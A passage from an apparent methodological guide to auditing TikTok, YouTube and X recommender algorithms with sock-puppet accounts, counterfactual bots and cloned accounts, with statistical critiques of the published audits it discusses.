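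Location takes more work, because TikTok infers it from both the phone's GPS and its network address. Before installing the app, Ibrahim and colleagues faked the GPS position and routed each phone's traffic through their own servers, since TikTok might recognise a commercial VPN's addresses. An auditor who relies on a rented address should check which country it is in. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier TikTok audits in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* and found that some of their proxy servers were not in the advertised country. They suspect that this is why TikTok banned some of their accounts, five during the audit and 15 afterwards. In Italy the bans came so fast that they could not run the audit. Escher and colleagues avoided the problem by using machines in Kyrgyzstan, some in the capital, Bishkek, and some in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak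 Russian.

Bans are at least visible. Meßmer and Degeling warn that some recommender systems may detect sock puppets and treat them differently, in which case the auditor records a feed that no real user gets. (They also note that most platforms' terms of service forbid such accounts.)

The age given to a puppet account limits which users the results apply to. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their accounts ages from 22 to 24, so their findings concern young adults. Escher and colleagues indicated that a puppet was a child only through the videos it watched, because earlier YouTube audits had found no significant effect of the age in the account settings. That method would not suit a question about legal protections for minors, which depend on the platform knowing the user's age.

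The accounts being compared also have to run at the same time. If the Democratic accounts ran in June and the Republican ones in August, any difference between them might come from changes in the news. Chandio and colleagues synchronised their puppets to within a few seconds at every step, and Ibrahim and colleagues started accounts of both parties in every state each week.

### Seeding an interest and checking that it registered

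An auditor can signal an interest by watching, liking, following or searching, but the platform may not register the interest if the auditor chooses the wrong method. In a pilot, Yan and Wu had accounts passively watch many partisan videos, but the accounts' feeds did not become clearly partisan. They then had each account search for channels such as Fox News or MSNBC by name and watch ten videos from each. They think this worked better because users search for what they want, whereas they may spend time on a video for several reasons.

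Likes and follows can fail without any visible sign. Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their accounts. The watch histories matched what the bots had done almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. The same happened with non-automated accounts used only through the website. Actions in the mobile app were recorded as expected. An auditor who seeded accounts with likes on the website could conclude that TikTok ignores likes, when the likes may never have reached the recommender.

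Seeding also has to be equally strong on both sides of a comparison. Ibrahim and colleagues paired Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes, and each account watched recent videos from eight randomly chosen channels for a minute each. Several Republican channels had too few videos, so in Texas the Republican accounts watched 312 seeding videos on average and the Democratic ones 377. The researchers adjusted for this in their analysis. Weaker seeding should make a feed less partisan, so the shortfall is unlikely to explain why the Republican accounts' feeds were more partisan.

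Despite the pairing, the left-leaning and right-leaning channels also differed in who ran them. Seven of the twelve left-leaning channels belonged to members of Congress, such as Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, while the right-leaning channels mostly belonged to commentators and activists, including Tucker Carlson and Ben Shapiro. The two groups of accounts may therefore have signalled a preference for different kinds of video as well as for different parties.

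Before collecting any results, the auditor should check that the seeding worked. Otherwise, if two accounts get similar feeds, the auditor can't tell whether the algorithm treats both interests alike or never detected either. Yan and Wu required that more than 35% of an account's recommended videos be political and that the intended side outnumber the other. Of their 20 seeded accounts, 17 passed, four of them only after extra days of seeding. On average, 45% of the videos recommended to the left-leaning accounts were left-leaning and 5% were right-leaning. For the right-leaning accounts, 41% were right-leaning and 6% were left-leaning.

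Yan and Wu dropped the three accounts that failed. Dropping them is reasonable for studying what TikTok shows to users whose leaning it has detected, but would be circular for testing whether partisan viewing leads to a partisan feed.

### Recording the feed and retiring the accounts

Recording a TikTok feed is difficult because videos play automatically, and watching one to record it gives the recommender new information. Yan and Wu avoided this by requesting each account's feed from TikTok's servers, reading the identifiers of the first ten videos in the response, and closing the session before anything played. Ten requests per account yielded about 60 videos instead of 100, because some requests failed. They then watched the videos in a separate browser.

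To collect six days of recommendations, Ibrahim and colleagues had their accounts watch every video for up to ten seconds, whatever its subject. A fixed watch time is simple and treats both parties alike, but it isn't a neutral signal, because ten seconds covers all of a short clip but suggests a quick rejection of a long one. It also did nothing to maintain the seeded interest. The share of political videos jumped after seeding and then declined, though it stayed well above that of the unseeded accounts. A longer recording phase would presumably have found a smaller partisan difference.

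An audit of where browsing leads should include the recommender's further learning in what it measures. Escher and colleagues had their puppets take eight steps, either opening a recommendation or returning to the homepage at each one. The route affects the result, and each puppet can follow only one. Chandio and colleagues audited YouTube with 40 recommendations per video, which gives 1,600 possible routes after two clicks and 64,000 after three. They explored five routes per tree of recommendations, each with its own puppet.

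If a puppet is reused, its earlier activity may still affect its recommendations. Escher and colleagues used each puppet only once, while Ibrahim and colleagues reset their phones to factory settings every week and created new accounts. Clearing an account's watch history is easier. Chandio and colleagues found that doing so significantly changed the popularity and topics of YouTube's recommendations, which suggests that it removes much of the seeding's effect, but they did not check whether a cleared account behaves like a new one.

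An auditor should request the platform's records of an account before deleting it, since afterwards there may be no way to discover that the account's likes never registered. The auditor should also keep the full list of recommended videos. Mosnar and colleagues could not recalculate the results of the audits they repeated because nobody had published such lists. They also could not tell, without the lists, whether TikTok's algorithm had changed or only the videos on the platform.

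### The partisan skew on TikTok

Ibrahim and colleagues ran their audit from 30 April to 11 November 2024, in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each week they started three Democratic and three Republican accounts in each state, plus three unseeded accounts in Georgia. Over 27 weeks that made 567 runs, of which they could use 323. TikTok banned some accounts, and others lost their internet connection, including all those in Texas for about a month. To keep the comparison fair, they matched accounts of opposite parties from the same state and week, cut the longer record in each pair to the length of the shorter one, and discarded pairs with fewer than 150 videos each. They preregistered the study shortly before data collection ended and before analysing the data.

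The accounts watched about 394,000 videos, including those used for seeding. Three language models used transcripts to label the recommended videos by majority vote. The results directly cover only the 22.8% of unique videos that had transcripts, but the researchers found a similar partisan mix in a sample of the rest.

Republican accounts received about 11.8% more videos aligned with their own party than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side. The paper's introduction gives these figures as 11.5% and 8.0%, and the number of runs as 381. The difference in own-party videos was statistically significant in all three states.

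These figures are probably percentage points. The researchers scored each account by subtracting the Democratic-aligned share of its political videos from the Republican-aligned share. If the Democratic accounts' political videos were 45% Democratic and 20% Republican, their score would be −0.25. Adding 11.8 points to the own-party share and subtracting 7.5 from the opposing share would give the Republican accounts 56.8% and 12.5%, for a score of +0.443. If TikTok had treated the parties symmetrically, the two scores would sum to zero. Here they sum to 0.193, close to the paper's overall gap of about 0.2.

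The researchers then tested whether Republican videos were simply more popular. They simulated a recommender that picks videos at random, with a higher chance of picking those with more likes, comments, plays, shares or followers. They tried 16 versions of this rule, each with three ways of treating older videos. None of the 48 simulations came close to the observed gap, and most favoured the Democrats. The test is limited because its videos came from the audit's own collection, so TikTok had already selected them, and because a video's likes depend partly on how often TikTok has recommended it.

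Another possibility was that Democrats engage with Republican videos more than Republicans do with Democratic ones, which would lead an engagement-based ranker to show Democrats more videos from the other party. The comments didn't support this. About 13.4% of comments on Democratic videos were Republican-aligned, while 10.3% of comments on Republican videos were Democratic-aligned, a difference that could easily be chance. But people may watch an opponent's video to the end without commenting, and outsiders can't see how long they watch.

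This makes watch time the most obvious remaining explanation. The researchers calculated that a hidden measure of engagement would have to favour Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as likes, comments, plays and shares do together, and they think such a measure is unlikely to exist. Their calculation doesn't rule out watch time, because we have no reason to assume that watch time differs between the parties by about as much as likes do.

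The skew came mainly from attacks on the other party. Videos criticising Democrats were the most likely to reach accounts seeded with the opposite leaning. Democratic accounts also made up 27% of the appearances of Donald Trump's own videos, while Republican accounts made up 15% for Kamala Harris's. Watch time could explain this too, if users linger on attacks that annoy them.

Every account behaved in the same way after seeding, so users' own behaviour is a poor explanation for the difference, but the audit can't distinguish between the other four candidate causes. The audit is also hard to repeat. The researchers had planned to continue until after the inauguration in January 2025, but they had to stop because TikTok stepped up its detection of bots after 11 November.

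### Twin accounts and the design effect

Two accounts that do exactly the same things still get different feeds, by chance or because of the platform's own experiments. To measure this variation, the auditor sets up twin accounts and operates them identically. If twins typically differ by five percentage points in their share of accident videos, a five-point difference between Marta's puppet and another account could be due to this variation alone.

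Mosnar and colleagues ran twin accounts on TikTok and measured the hashtag overlap between pairs of videos, which is the number of hashtags two videos share divided by the total number of different hashtags on them. The overlap averaged 10% when one video came from each twin's feed and about 20% when both came from the same feed. Videos in one feed therefore resemble each other more than they resemble those in a twin's feed, even when neither account has expressed a preference.

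For this reason, an auditor can't treat each video as an independent observation. Once an account has received one accident video, the next video is more likely to be another. Suppose each account sees m videos, and r is the correlation between any two videos from the same account, that is, how far knowing about one helps to predict the other. If a single video has variance v, the variance of the account's total consists of m variances of size v and m(m − 1) covariances of size rv. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the account's average:

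variance = (v ÷ m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

If the videos are independent, r is zero and the variance is v ÷ m. Survey statisticians call the rest of the formula, 1 + (m − 1)r, the design effect. Dividing the number of videos by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent videos that would give the same amount of information.

An audit with 20 accounts and 300 videos per account collects 6,000 videos. If r, the correlation between videos shown to the same account, is only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + (299 × 0.05) = 15.95, and the effective sample size is 6,000 ÷ 15.95, or about 376. If 20% of the videos show accidents, the correct margin of error is ±4 percentage points, but an analysis that ignores the correlation reports ±1.

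Collecting more videos from the same 20 accounts would hardly help, because their effective sample size approaches a limit of 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 as m, the number of videos per account, grows. Spreading the same 6,000 videos over 200 accounts, with 30 each, reduces the design effect to 2.45 and raises the effective sample size to about 2,449. An auditor with a limited budget should usually buy more accounts instead of running the existing ones for longer.

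Twins also let the auditor estimate the correlation r. If videos were independent and 20% showed accidents, the share of accident videos would have a standard deviation of 2.3 points across accounts with 300 videos each. If the standard deviation across twins is 9.2 points, the variance is about 16 times as large as expected, which implies an r of 0.05.

The safest analysis reduces each account to a single number, such as its share of accident videos, and compares the numbers. With ten seeded accounts, ten unseeded ones and a standard deviation of 9.2 points, the difference between the groups would have to be nearly nine points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The auditor can estimate this threshold before the main audit by running a pilot with a few twin accounts.

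### Comment sections and children's videos

Yan and Wu built the comparison with twins into their main test. For each of 65 politically neutral videos about the election, they measured how much the comments differed between every pair of accounts. They then asked whether accounts of opposite leanings differed more than accounts of the same leaning. Their statistic, called ANOSIM R, ranks all the pairs from most to least similar:

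R = (mean rank of pairs from different groups − mean rank of pairs from the same group) ÷ (N(N − 1) ÷ 4)

N is the number of accounts. Two left-leaning and two right-leaning accounts make six pairs. If the two same-group pairs are the most similar, their mean rank is 1.5 and the other four pairs' mean rank is 4.5, so R is (4.5 − 1.5) ÷ 3 = 1, the maximum. An R near zero means the groups differ no more than twins do.

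The auditor checks whether R could be high by chance by shuffling the group labels many times and recalculating R each time. Four accounts are too few for this test to produce convincing evidence, because there are only three ways to divide them into two pairs, so even a perfect result would occur by chance one time in three. Yan and Wu's nine left-leaning and eight right-leaning accounts can be divided into groups of those sizes in 24,310 ways.

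All the accounts saw nearly the same comments, but the order sometimes depended on their politics. R for the order was close to zero for most videos but exceeded 0.25 for more than a quarter. The order differed most between left- and right-leaning accounts on videos where one side dominated the discussion. It is less clear whether TikTok moved comments that matched an account's politics to the top. Only five of the videos with strong reordering had enough comments from both sides to test this, and all five came from C-SPAN's channel. On some of them, right-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning comments near the top, but the results for left-leaning comments went in both directions.

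In Kyrgyzstan, the mix of languages YouTube showed differed between its homepage, search results and recommendations. The homepage showed new visitors in Bishkek about as many Kyrgyz videos as Russian ones, and the mix in Kochkor was not significantly different. Searches for things that interest children returned more Russian results than searches for things that interest adults, even when Escher and colleagues entered every term in both languages. Puppets that had watched ten Kyrgyz children's videos at first received mostly Kyrgyz recommendations, but by the eighth step of browsing, English videos and videos without words each outnumbered Kyrgyz ones. Puppets that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults received Kyrgyz recommendations throughout.

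The paper also reports that these child puppets received fewer Kyrgyz recommendations than new users did. That comparison is weaker because it compares recommendations from a browsing session with those on a homepage, which may differ for any user. The paper's regression formulas have no term for the individual puppet, so they don't account for correlation among a puppet's recommendations. Each browsing puppet contributed 48 recommendations. If the within-puppet correlation were 0.05, the design effect would be 3.35 and the published confidence intervals would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.8. The largest differences would still hold, but the late lead of English over Kyrgyz (p = 0.01) might not.

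Escher and colleagues leave the mechanism open and name the supply of videos and their popularity as candidates. They argue against supply because two Kyrgyz children's channels alone offer more than 1,300 hours of video, and because English, the most common language on YouTube, did not dominate the recommendations. But 1,300 hours may be plenty for one child and still a small share of the videos available to recommend. Whatever the cause, parents can use the finding that puppets simulating a child who shared a device with an adult who watched Kyrgyz videos received more Kyrgyz recommendations than puppets simulating a child with a separate device.

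### Tests of the method itself

Published audits of YouTube contradict each other, with some finding that it promotes popular videos and others that it leads users to obscure and extreme ones. Chandio and colleagues suspected that the methods were partly responsible. They seeded puppets with 32 videos, either mainstream or fringe, then had each puppet open one more video and follow recommendations from it for ten steps. To separate real effects from noise, they compared differences between configurations with differences between identical puppets.

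The starting video generally mattered more than the 32 seeding videos before it. For puppets seeded with fringe videos, replacing an obscure starting video with a popular one changed the average view count of the recommendations by 2.87 million more than noise would explain. Changing all 32 seeding videos had an effect of 0.84 or 1.82 million, depending on the starting video. The number of steps mattered even more. The recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth. Two auditors studying the same algorithm could therefore reach opposite conclusions about obscure videos because one stopped earlier.

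The paper also offers ways to save money. Watching 10% of each video instead of 25%, 50% or all of it made no significant difference, nor did loading a video's address instead of clicking on it. An auditor should rely on this cautiously, because each configuration had only four trees. In the comparison of watching half and a quarter of each video, the confidence interval ran from −3.5 to +1.5 million views, wide enough to include an effect as large as the starting video's. The advice would be wrong on TikTok, where Mosnar and colleagues found that watching had the strongest influence of any action they tested.

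*Auditing the audits* (2024) tests the method on a platform whose rules are known. It trains models on the recorded behaviour of 739 Twitter users, uses them to rank posts for 6,363 simulated users based on real French accounts, and compares what an auditor would conclude from different kinds of puppet. For puppets following between 10 and 100 accounts, the median post was 2.8 hours old in the chronological feed and 4.8 hours old in the ranked feed. For puppets following a realistic number of accounts, the figures were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours. Three-quarters of real users follow more than 150 accounts, so puppets that follow too few make the ranked feed look much closer to the chronological one than it is for real users.

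Reading too few posts has the opposite effect. An auditor who recorded only the top ten posts would find that ranking reduced author diversity by 40%, compared with 30% for sessions of realistic length. The median real session was 30 posts.

The simulation also casts doubt on political findings that pool all users. Across all simulated users, ranking amplified right-wing members of parliament more than left-wing ones, as Huszár and colleagues had found on Twitter. When the researchers separated users by their politics, the ranking mostly favoured whichever politicians a user agreed with. An auditor using sock-puppet accounts of only one leaning could easily mistake this for a bias towards one party. The simulation leaves out feedback between users and the algorithm, as well as posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, so its numbers can't be applied to the real platform.

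A sound audit may still go out of date. Mosnar and colleagues repeated experiments that other researchers had run on TikTok more than three years earlier. In the earlier work, following a creator influenced the feed most, but in the repeat, watching videos did. The overlap between the feeds of identical accounts had fallen from 35% to 10%. Changes in method, including the missing follows, may explain some of this, but TikTok had also changed. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in twenty a livestream, and the old programs couldn't handle either.

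### Replacing brittle scripts

Most sock puppets are scripts that find buttons by their place in the page's code, so they stop working when the platform changes its layout. Repeating the TikTok audits took Mosnar and colleagues about nine person-months, and the layout changed several times while they worked. Scripts also decide what to watch by crude rules, such as whether a video has a certain hashtag.

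*AuditAgent* (Su, Chen et al., 2026) proposes using agents based on language models instead. The auditor demonstrates basic actions such as searching and swiping. The agent learns each button's position, appearance and place in the structure of the interface, so that it can find the button again after a change. It chooses videos according to a list of interests. The paper reports no tests of the system, so it is unclear how well the agents cope with a new layout or how closely they resemble real users.

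AuditAgent also flags risks automatically, using simple thresholds. For example, it reports a filter bubble if the share of videos on the agent's favourite topics rises by more than a set amount. The paper doesn't say how to choose that amount, which should depend on how much twins differ. The test for unfairness has a more basic flaw. An agent watches equal amounts of two topics, such as scientific rumours and serious technology, and AuditAgent flags any large difference in how often each appears afterwards. A neutral recommender would fail this test if people uploaded far more videos about one topic than the other.

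*D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), from the AI-Auditology project at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Slovakia, describes puppets for TikTok and YouTube Shorts that react to the content of each video. In one audit, a speech recognition model transcribed the video, a language model labelled its topic and stance, and a fixed rule determined the puppet's response. If the video matched the puppet's interest, the puppet watched it in full, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise it moved on after a second or two. On a test set of 350 videos, the language model was 95% to 98% accurate on topics and 90% to 100% accurate on stances, depending on the subject.

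Labelling speed matters as much as accuracy. Many videos last only 10 to 15 seconds, so if labelling takes more than a few seconds, the platform may treat the delay as interest. Errors also do more damage than they would in labelling after the audit, because the puppet acts on them. If 10 of 250 recommended videos match a puppet's interest and the model wrongly accepts 2% of the other 240, the puppet likes about five irrelevant videos along with the ten relevant ones. About a third of its likes then give the recommender misleading information about the puppet's interest.

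KInIT used such puppets to test whether TikTok obeys the EU's ban on advertising to minors based on profiling. The researchers created accounts for minors and adults with the same interests in beauty, fitness, gaming or politics. They found no sign that TikTok was targeting minors by interest with the advertisements companies buy through its own system, so an audit that counted only these would have found TikTok compliant. But promotional videos by influencers closely matched the minors' interests, especially when the creators had not disclosed that they were advertising.

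A person still has to help create the project's accounts, because platforms may ask for a phone number or set CAPTCHAs. KInIT's *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok* also recommends running audits continuously and on several platforms at once, so that researchers can follow changes instead of relying on a single result that may soon be out of date.

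## Separating the algorithm's effect from the user's choices

Marta's auditor can use sock puppets to see what the platform recommends to an account that watches road accidents. But Marta may have watched some of those videos only because the feed offered them, and might have looked for others anyway. To estimate how much the algorithm contributed, the auditor needs a counterfactual test, which compares what happened with what would have happened if one factor had been different.

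### What an ordinary sock-puppet audit measures

*From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) describes a typical design. During the 2022 French presidential campaign, bots opened YouTube's "National News" section in a browser without cookies, picked a video at random and let autoplay choose the next four. At each step they recorded 20 recommendations. The bots had no viewing history or preferences, so the audit shows where YouTube leads a new visitor who watches whatever autoplay selects.

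Real users pick a few recommendations and ignore the rest, and accounting for this can reverse an audit's conclusion. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) showed this in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, using a simulation of 600 users and 600 items on five political topics. The recommender offered each user 20 items at a time, favouring those that similar users had consumed. Far-left and far-right items appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. Some simulated users chose among the recommendations at random, much as a bot does. When they began with one far-right item, the far-right share of their recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. Other simulated users chose according to their tastes, and on average they consumed fewer far-left and far-right items than they would have without a recommender.

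The simulation can make that last comparison because it specifies what everyone likes. Each item has a certain utility for each user, and a topic's share of what the user would consume without a recommender is

relative utility = total utility of the topic's items ÷ total utility of all items

If far-right items have a relative utility of 25% for a user, the topic counts as amplified in the model only when they make up more than 25% of what that user consumes. Far-right items behave this way in the model because few people want them, not because they are extreme, and the same would be true of videos about another niche topic, such as Japanese carpentry. The researchers tried only one set of parameters, and they offer the model as a possible explanation of conflicting findings about YouTube, not as a realistic description of it.

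Outside a simulation, nobody can observe what a user would have watched without recommendations. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks up winter gloves on Amazon, sees a hat among the recommendations and clicks on it. Simply counting clicks attributes that visit to the recommender, although the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Earlier counts of this kind attributed roughly 10% to 30% of sites' activity to recommenders, but the paper argues that the true figure could be much lower.

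Records of real people's viewing have a different gap, because they contain what people clicked on but not what the platform offered them. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) argues that neither kind of evidence can show how much bias a recommender causes. For example, partisan videos might make up 30% of what a user watches by following every recommendation, and 40% of what an otherwise identical user watches by ignoring them all. An ordinary audit would correctly report that YouTube recommends partisan videos to the first user, even though the recommender has not made that user's viewing more partisan.

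An ordinary audit can still answer the narrower question of what the algorithm recommends on the basis of the follow network alone. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, call this the algorithm's "priors". During the 2022 US midterm elections, they ran accounts that followed other users but never liked, posted or replied. The 18 usable accounts were divided into groups, and in every group the algorithmic feed leaned slightly further right than the chronological feed, but whom an account followed affected the lean more. These findings don't extend to people who like and reply, and the researchers don't claim that they do.

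### Counterfactual bots

Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave several bots the same real person's history and then had them behave differently. The histories came from a Nielsen panel that recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 people in the United States between October 2021 and December 2022. The researchers selected 125 "focal users", each represented by a sequence of 120 videos. Thirty-two of the sequences were almost entirely centrist, and 93 contained varying amounts of far-right news. Far-right histories made up only 1.12% of the sample they drew from, so a random selection of 125 would have included one or two.

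Four bots, logged in to Google accounts, watched the focal user's first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about each bot. The control bot then watched the focal user's next 60 videos, while the other three followed fixed rules for 60 videos. The "up next" bot always picked the first video in the sidebar, the "random sidebar" bot picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and the "random homepage" bot picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers repeated this an average of 2.61 times per focal user, which produced 1,304 trajectories.

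The quantity they estimate is

preference = partisan score of the control bot's videos − partisan score of the rule-following bot's videos

A positive value means the person went on to watch more partisan videos than the recommender alone would have supplied. Each video has the score of its channel, negative on the left and positive on the right. The average is zero and the standard deviation is 0.08, and a video counts as far-right above 0.16.

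The estimated preference was 0.029 for the up-next rule, 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 (about 0.6 standard deviations) for the random homepage. So, on average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the people whose histories they had copied. The gap was small for centrist users and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. Results were similar in an additional experiment with far-left histories, and in one where the bots for the heaviest far-right viewers subscribed to those viewers' three favourite channels.

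The three coefficients come from a regression that also includes the step number and the numbers of centrist, right-wing and far-right videos among the first 60. As the researchers write the formula, each coefficient is the predicted gap at step zero for a user who had watched none of those videos, not the average gap. Each far-right video in the history adds about 0.003 to the up-next gap, so ten add roughly as much as the up-next coefficient.

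The regression also has no term for the individual focal user, although videos from one trajectory resemble each other. Each focal user contributes about 157 videos per rule. If the correlation among one user's videos were 0.05, as in the earlier example of accident videos, the confidence intervals should be about three times as wide. The interval for the smallest coefficient would then widen from 0.013–0.019 to about 0.007–0.025, which still excludes zero.

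The evidence against a gradual drift towards extreme videos is less clear. The paper reports the effect of each further step as 0.000 and not significant, but an effect of 0.0004 per step would also round to 0.000 and add up to 0.024 over 60 steps. In an earlier version, posted in 2023, Hosseinmardi and colleagues marked this effect as highly significant for the up-next rule.

A deeper problem is that the control bot replays what the person watched while YouTube was making recommendations, some of which the person presumably followed, so it does not show what they would have watched without a recommender. For example, someone might have an average score of 0.05 without recommendations. With them, the person picks the most partisan ones and reaches 0.15, while a bot that always takes the first recommendation reaches 0.10. The estimated preference is 0.15 − 0.10 = +0.05, and the recommender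 appears to have a moderating effect, although it has tripled the person's score. The design therefore estimates how a person's actual choices differ from those of a bot that simply follows recommendations. It counts any effect that years of recommendations had on the person's tastes as preference.

Within those limits, the design can show whether a recommender overreacts to a burst of similar videos. This matters to Marta, whose feed changed after she watched four accident videos. Earlier research had found that people who watch several far-right videos in quick succession watch more of them afterwards, but it could not establish whether the recommender had overreacted. Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied focal users whose first 60 videos ended with such a burst. The gap between these users and the rule-following bots was larger after longer bursts, which suggests that the bursts reflected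 a change in the users' interests and that the recommender did not overreact to them.

They also measured forgetting time, the number of videos a user must watch after changing habits before the recommendations look like those of a user who never had the old habit. Bots imitated 44 far-right viewers for 30 or 120 videos and then switched to a centrist viewer's history. The far-right history stopped affecting the sidebar within roughly 30 videos, however long it had been. The homepage became neutral on average in about the same time, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90 videos, and they declined more slowly after a longer history. If YouTube treats accident videos the same way, Marta could clear them from the sidebar by watching about 30 videos on other subjects, but not by just closing the app.

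The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and the results cover only desktop viewing. About 20% of the videos had no partisan score, so the researchers repeated the analysis with estimated scores to check whether leaving out those videos affected the results.

### Language-model agents with fixed behaviour

Platforms may also treat users differently because of who they appear to be. If a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old get different feeds, X may be responding to their ages or to the different posts they like. An ordinary sock-puppet audit has the same problem if the auditor gives the "older" puppet a different script.

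Morosini and colleagues kept behaviour constant by having a language model, GPT-4o, make each account's decisions. A prompt describes a persona, including age, gender, location, race, education and one of the political types defined by the Pew Research Center. The model reads each post and decides whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The researchers call this fixed rule for reacting to posts a policy, π. If S is an attribute that the platform can see and Y is the outcome, the policy-conditional signal response is

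Δ_π(s₁, s₀) = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

where E stands for the expected value. Suppose 40 accounts share the prompt of a 25-year-old, but half of them gave X a birth date that makes them 55. If toxic posts make up 6% of the feed for the accounts that look older and 5% for the others, the response is one percentage point. None of the accounts behaves like a 55-year-old, so the difference must come from the birth date or from chance. The rule stays fixed, but the actions need not. Once X shows the two groups different posts they will like different posts, and the response includes the consequences.

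The experiment was planned with 14 personas and 80 accounts for each, 1,120 in total. For each persona, 20 accounts would serve as a baseline, and three groups of 20 would differ from it in location, age or gender. X could infer location from the network address and gender from the display name. According to an appendix, many accounts failed X's verification and only 826 ran, so the groups had about 15 accounts on average. The experiment recorded more than 200,000 exposures to posts.

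Averaged over all personas, the altered attributes had no significant effect after correction for multiple testing. But opposite effects on different personas would cancel out in the average, for example if appearing female brought one persona more left-leaning posts and another fewer. Such effects could explain why 26 of the 252 results for individual personas were significant, about twice as many as expected by chance.

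That excess would be convincing if the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm. The expected number of false alarms would then be 12.6, with a standard deviation of √(252 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 3.5, and a count of 26 or more would occur less than once in 2,000 such audits.

But the tests overlap. A persona's three altered groups share one baseline group, so a baseline group that is unusual by chance can produce several false alarms together. Every right-leaning post also counts as political, so the outcomes overlap too. If this doubled the variance of the count, 26 would be 2.7 standard deviations above the expected number instead of 3.9. The usual standard errors also tend to be slightly too small when groups are small, which raises the rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 7%, chance would produce about 18 significant results. With both adjustments, 26 is about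 1.5 standard deviations above the expected number, and a count at least that high would happen by chance roughly one time in 14. Both adjustments are rough guesses, but they show how much the claim depends on assumptions.

Morosini and colleagues rely more on joint tests of whether all the attributes' effects on an outcome, across all personas, could be zero. The tests rejected this for all six outcomes, most strongly for left-leaning posts (p < 0.001) and least strongly for polarising ones (p = 0.022). Joint tests can allow for the shared baseline groups, but they depend on the same standard errors, so the weaker results are less secure.

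A randomisation test would avoid both problems. The auditor shuffles the labels "baseline", "location", "age" and "gender" among each persona's accounts, reruns the whole analysis, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often at least 26 results are significant. The shuffled data contain the same overlaps and small groups as the real data. The experiment also includes an accidental check, because one persona's altered location was in California, like its original one, and the researchers assigned network addresses by state. X had no obvious way to tell those two groups apart, so any significant difference between them is probably a false alarm.

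The agents were odd users. They opened the replies to 57% of the posts they saw, liked about 6%, and followed only 13 authors in over 243,000 decisions. This doesn't bias the comparison between groups with the same persona, but the estimated response applies to a user who behaves this way.

This separation matters more when comparing personas. X's algorithmic feed amplified toxic posts by 80.3% relative to the chronological feed for left-leaning personas. For right-leaning personas the figure was −4.0%, which was not significantly different from zero. X may treat the two groups differently, but the personas' policies also differ. If the left-leaning agents opened the replies under offensive posts more often, X may simply have shown them more of what appeared to interest them. An auditor could begin to check this by comparing how often each persona opened the replies to toxic posts.

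### Cloned accounts and the "Not interested" button

If Marta wants fewer accident videos, she can skip them or tell the platform she is not interested. To test whether this works, an auditor needs several accounts with the same viewing history, so that each can try a different control. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (*When 'For You' Isn't For You*, 2026) created such accounts on TikTok by cloning. They recorded the messages the app sent to TikTok's servers while one account watched videos, then altered the messages to appear to come from a new account and sent them again. The new account acquired the same viewing history without playing any videos.

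To check the method, the researchers made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. They then requested the next 200 recommendations for each account without playing them, so that the check would not influence the feed. The clones received far more cooking videos than three fresh accounts did, and the differences between the clones and the original were not statistically significant. The method copies what an account watched in its feed but not its searches.

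For accounts with the same history, the effect of a control is

effect = topic's share of the feed after using the control − topic's share after continuing to watch

In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped everything, and 4.75% for clones that marked them "Not interested". Compared with watching, skipping reduced the share of cooking videos by 14.5 percentage points and the button reduced it by 25.75, which brought the feed close to that of an account with no history. The clones that used the button had watched each cooking video first, so the button outweighed the interest they had just shown. The button is not easy to find on TikTok, because users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video.

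The researchers' significance tests treated the 400 videos in each group as independent, although each group's videos came from only two accounts. If videos from the same account had a correlation of 0.05, the 400 videos would be equivalent to about 37 independent ones. The effect of the button would still be significant at the researchers' 1% level, but the effect of skipping would not.

Repeating an experiment with new accounts provides better evidence. Kaplan and colleagues ran a longer experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In ten of the 15 runs, pressing the button left significantly fewer videos on the topic than skipping did. The other five runs showed no clear difference.

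They then had some of the accounts start watching the topic again. They counted a relapse when one of these accounts received significantly more videos on the topic than a matching account that kept rejecting them.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

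Relapse could happen even if TikTok takes users' earlier feedback into account. An account that watches cooking videos again gives a new signal, and a recommender that responds to viewing should react to it. To find out whether TikTok had kept a hidden record of the old interest, the auditor would need to compare this account with one that starts watching cooking videos for the first time. If the returning account's feed fills with cooking videos faster, the earlier interest still affects its recommendations. The fresh accounts in this experiment skipped everything, so they can't provide that comparison.

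Cloning would quickly expose the fault imagined earlier, in which an update reversed the sign on the weight for "not interested", because the clones that used the button would receive more accident videos than the clones that kept watching them. Real users' results may differ, because the clones had only one interest, rejected it every time and never replaced it with another.

### Two audits of YouTube that seem to disagree

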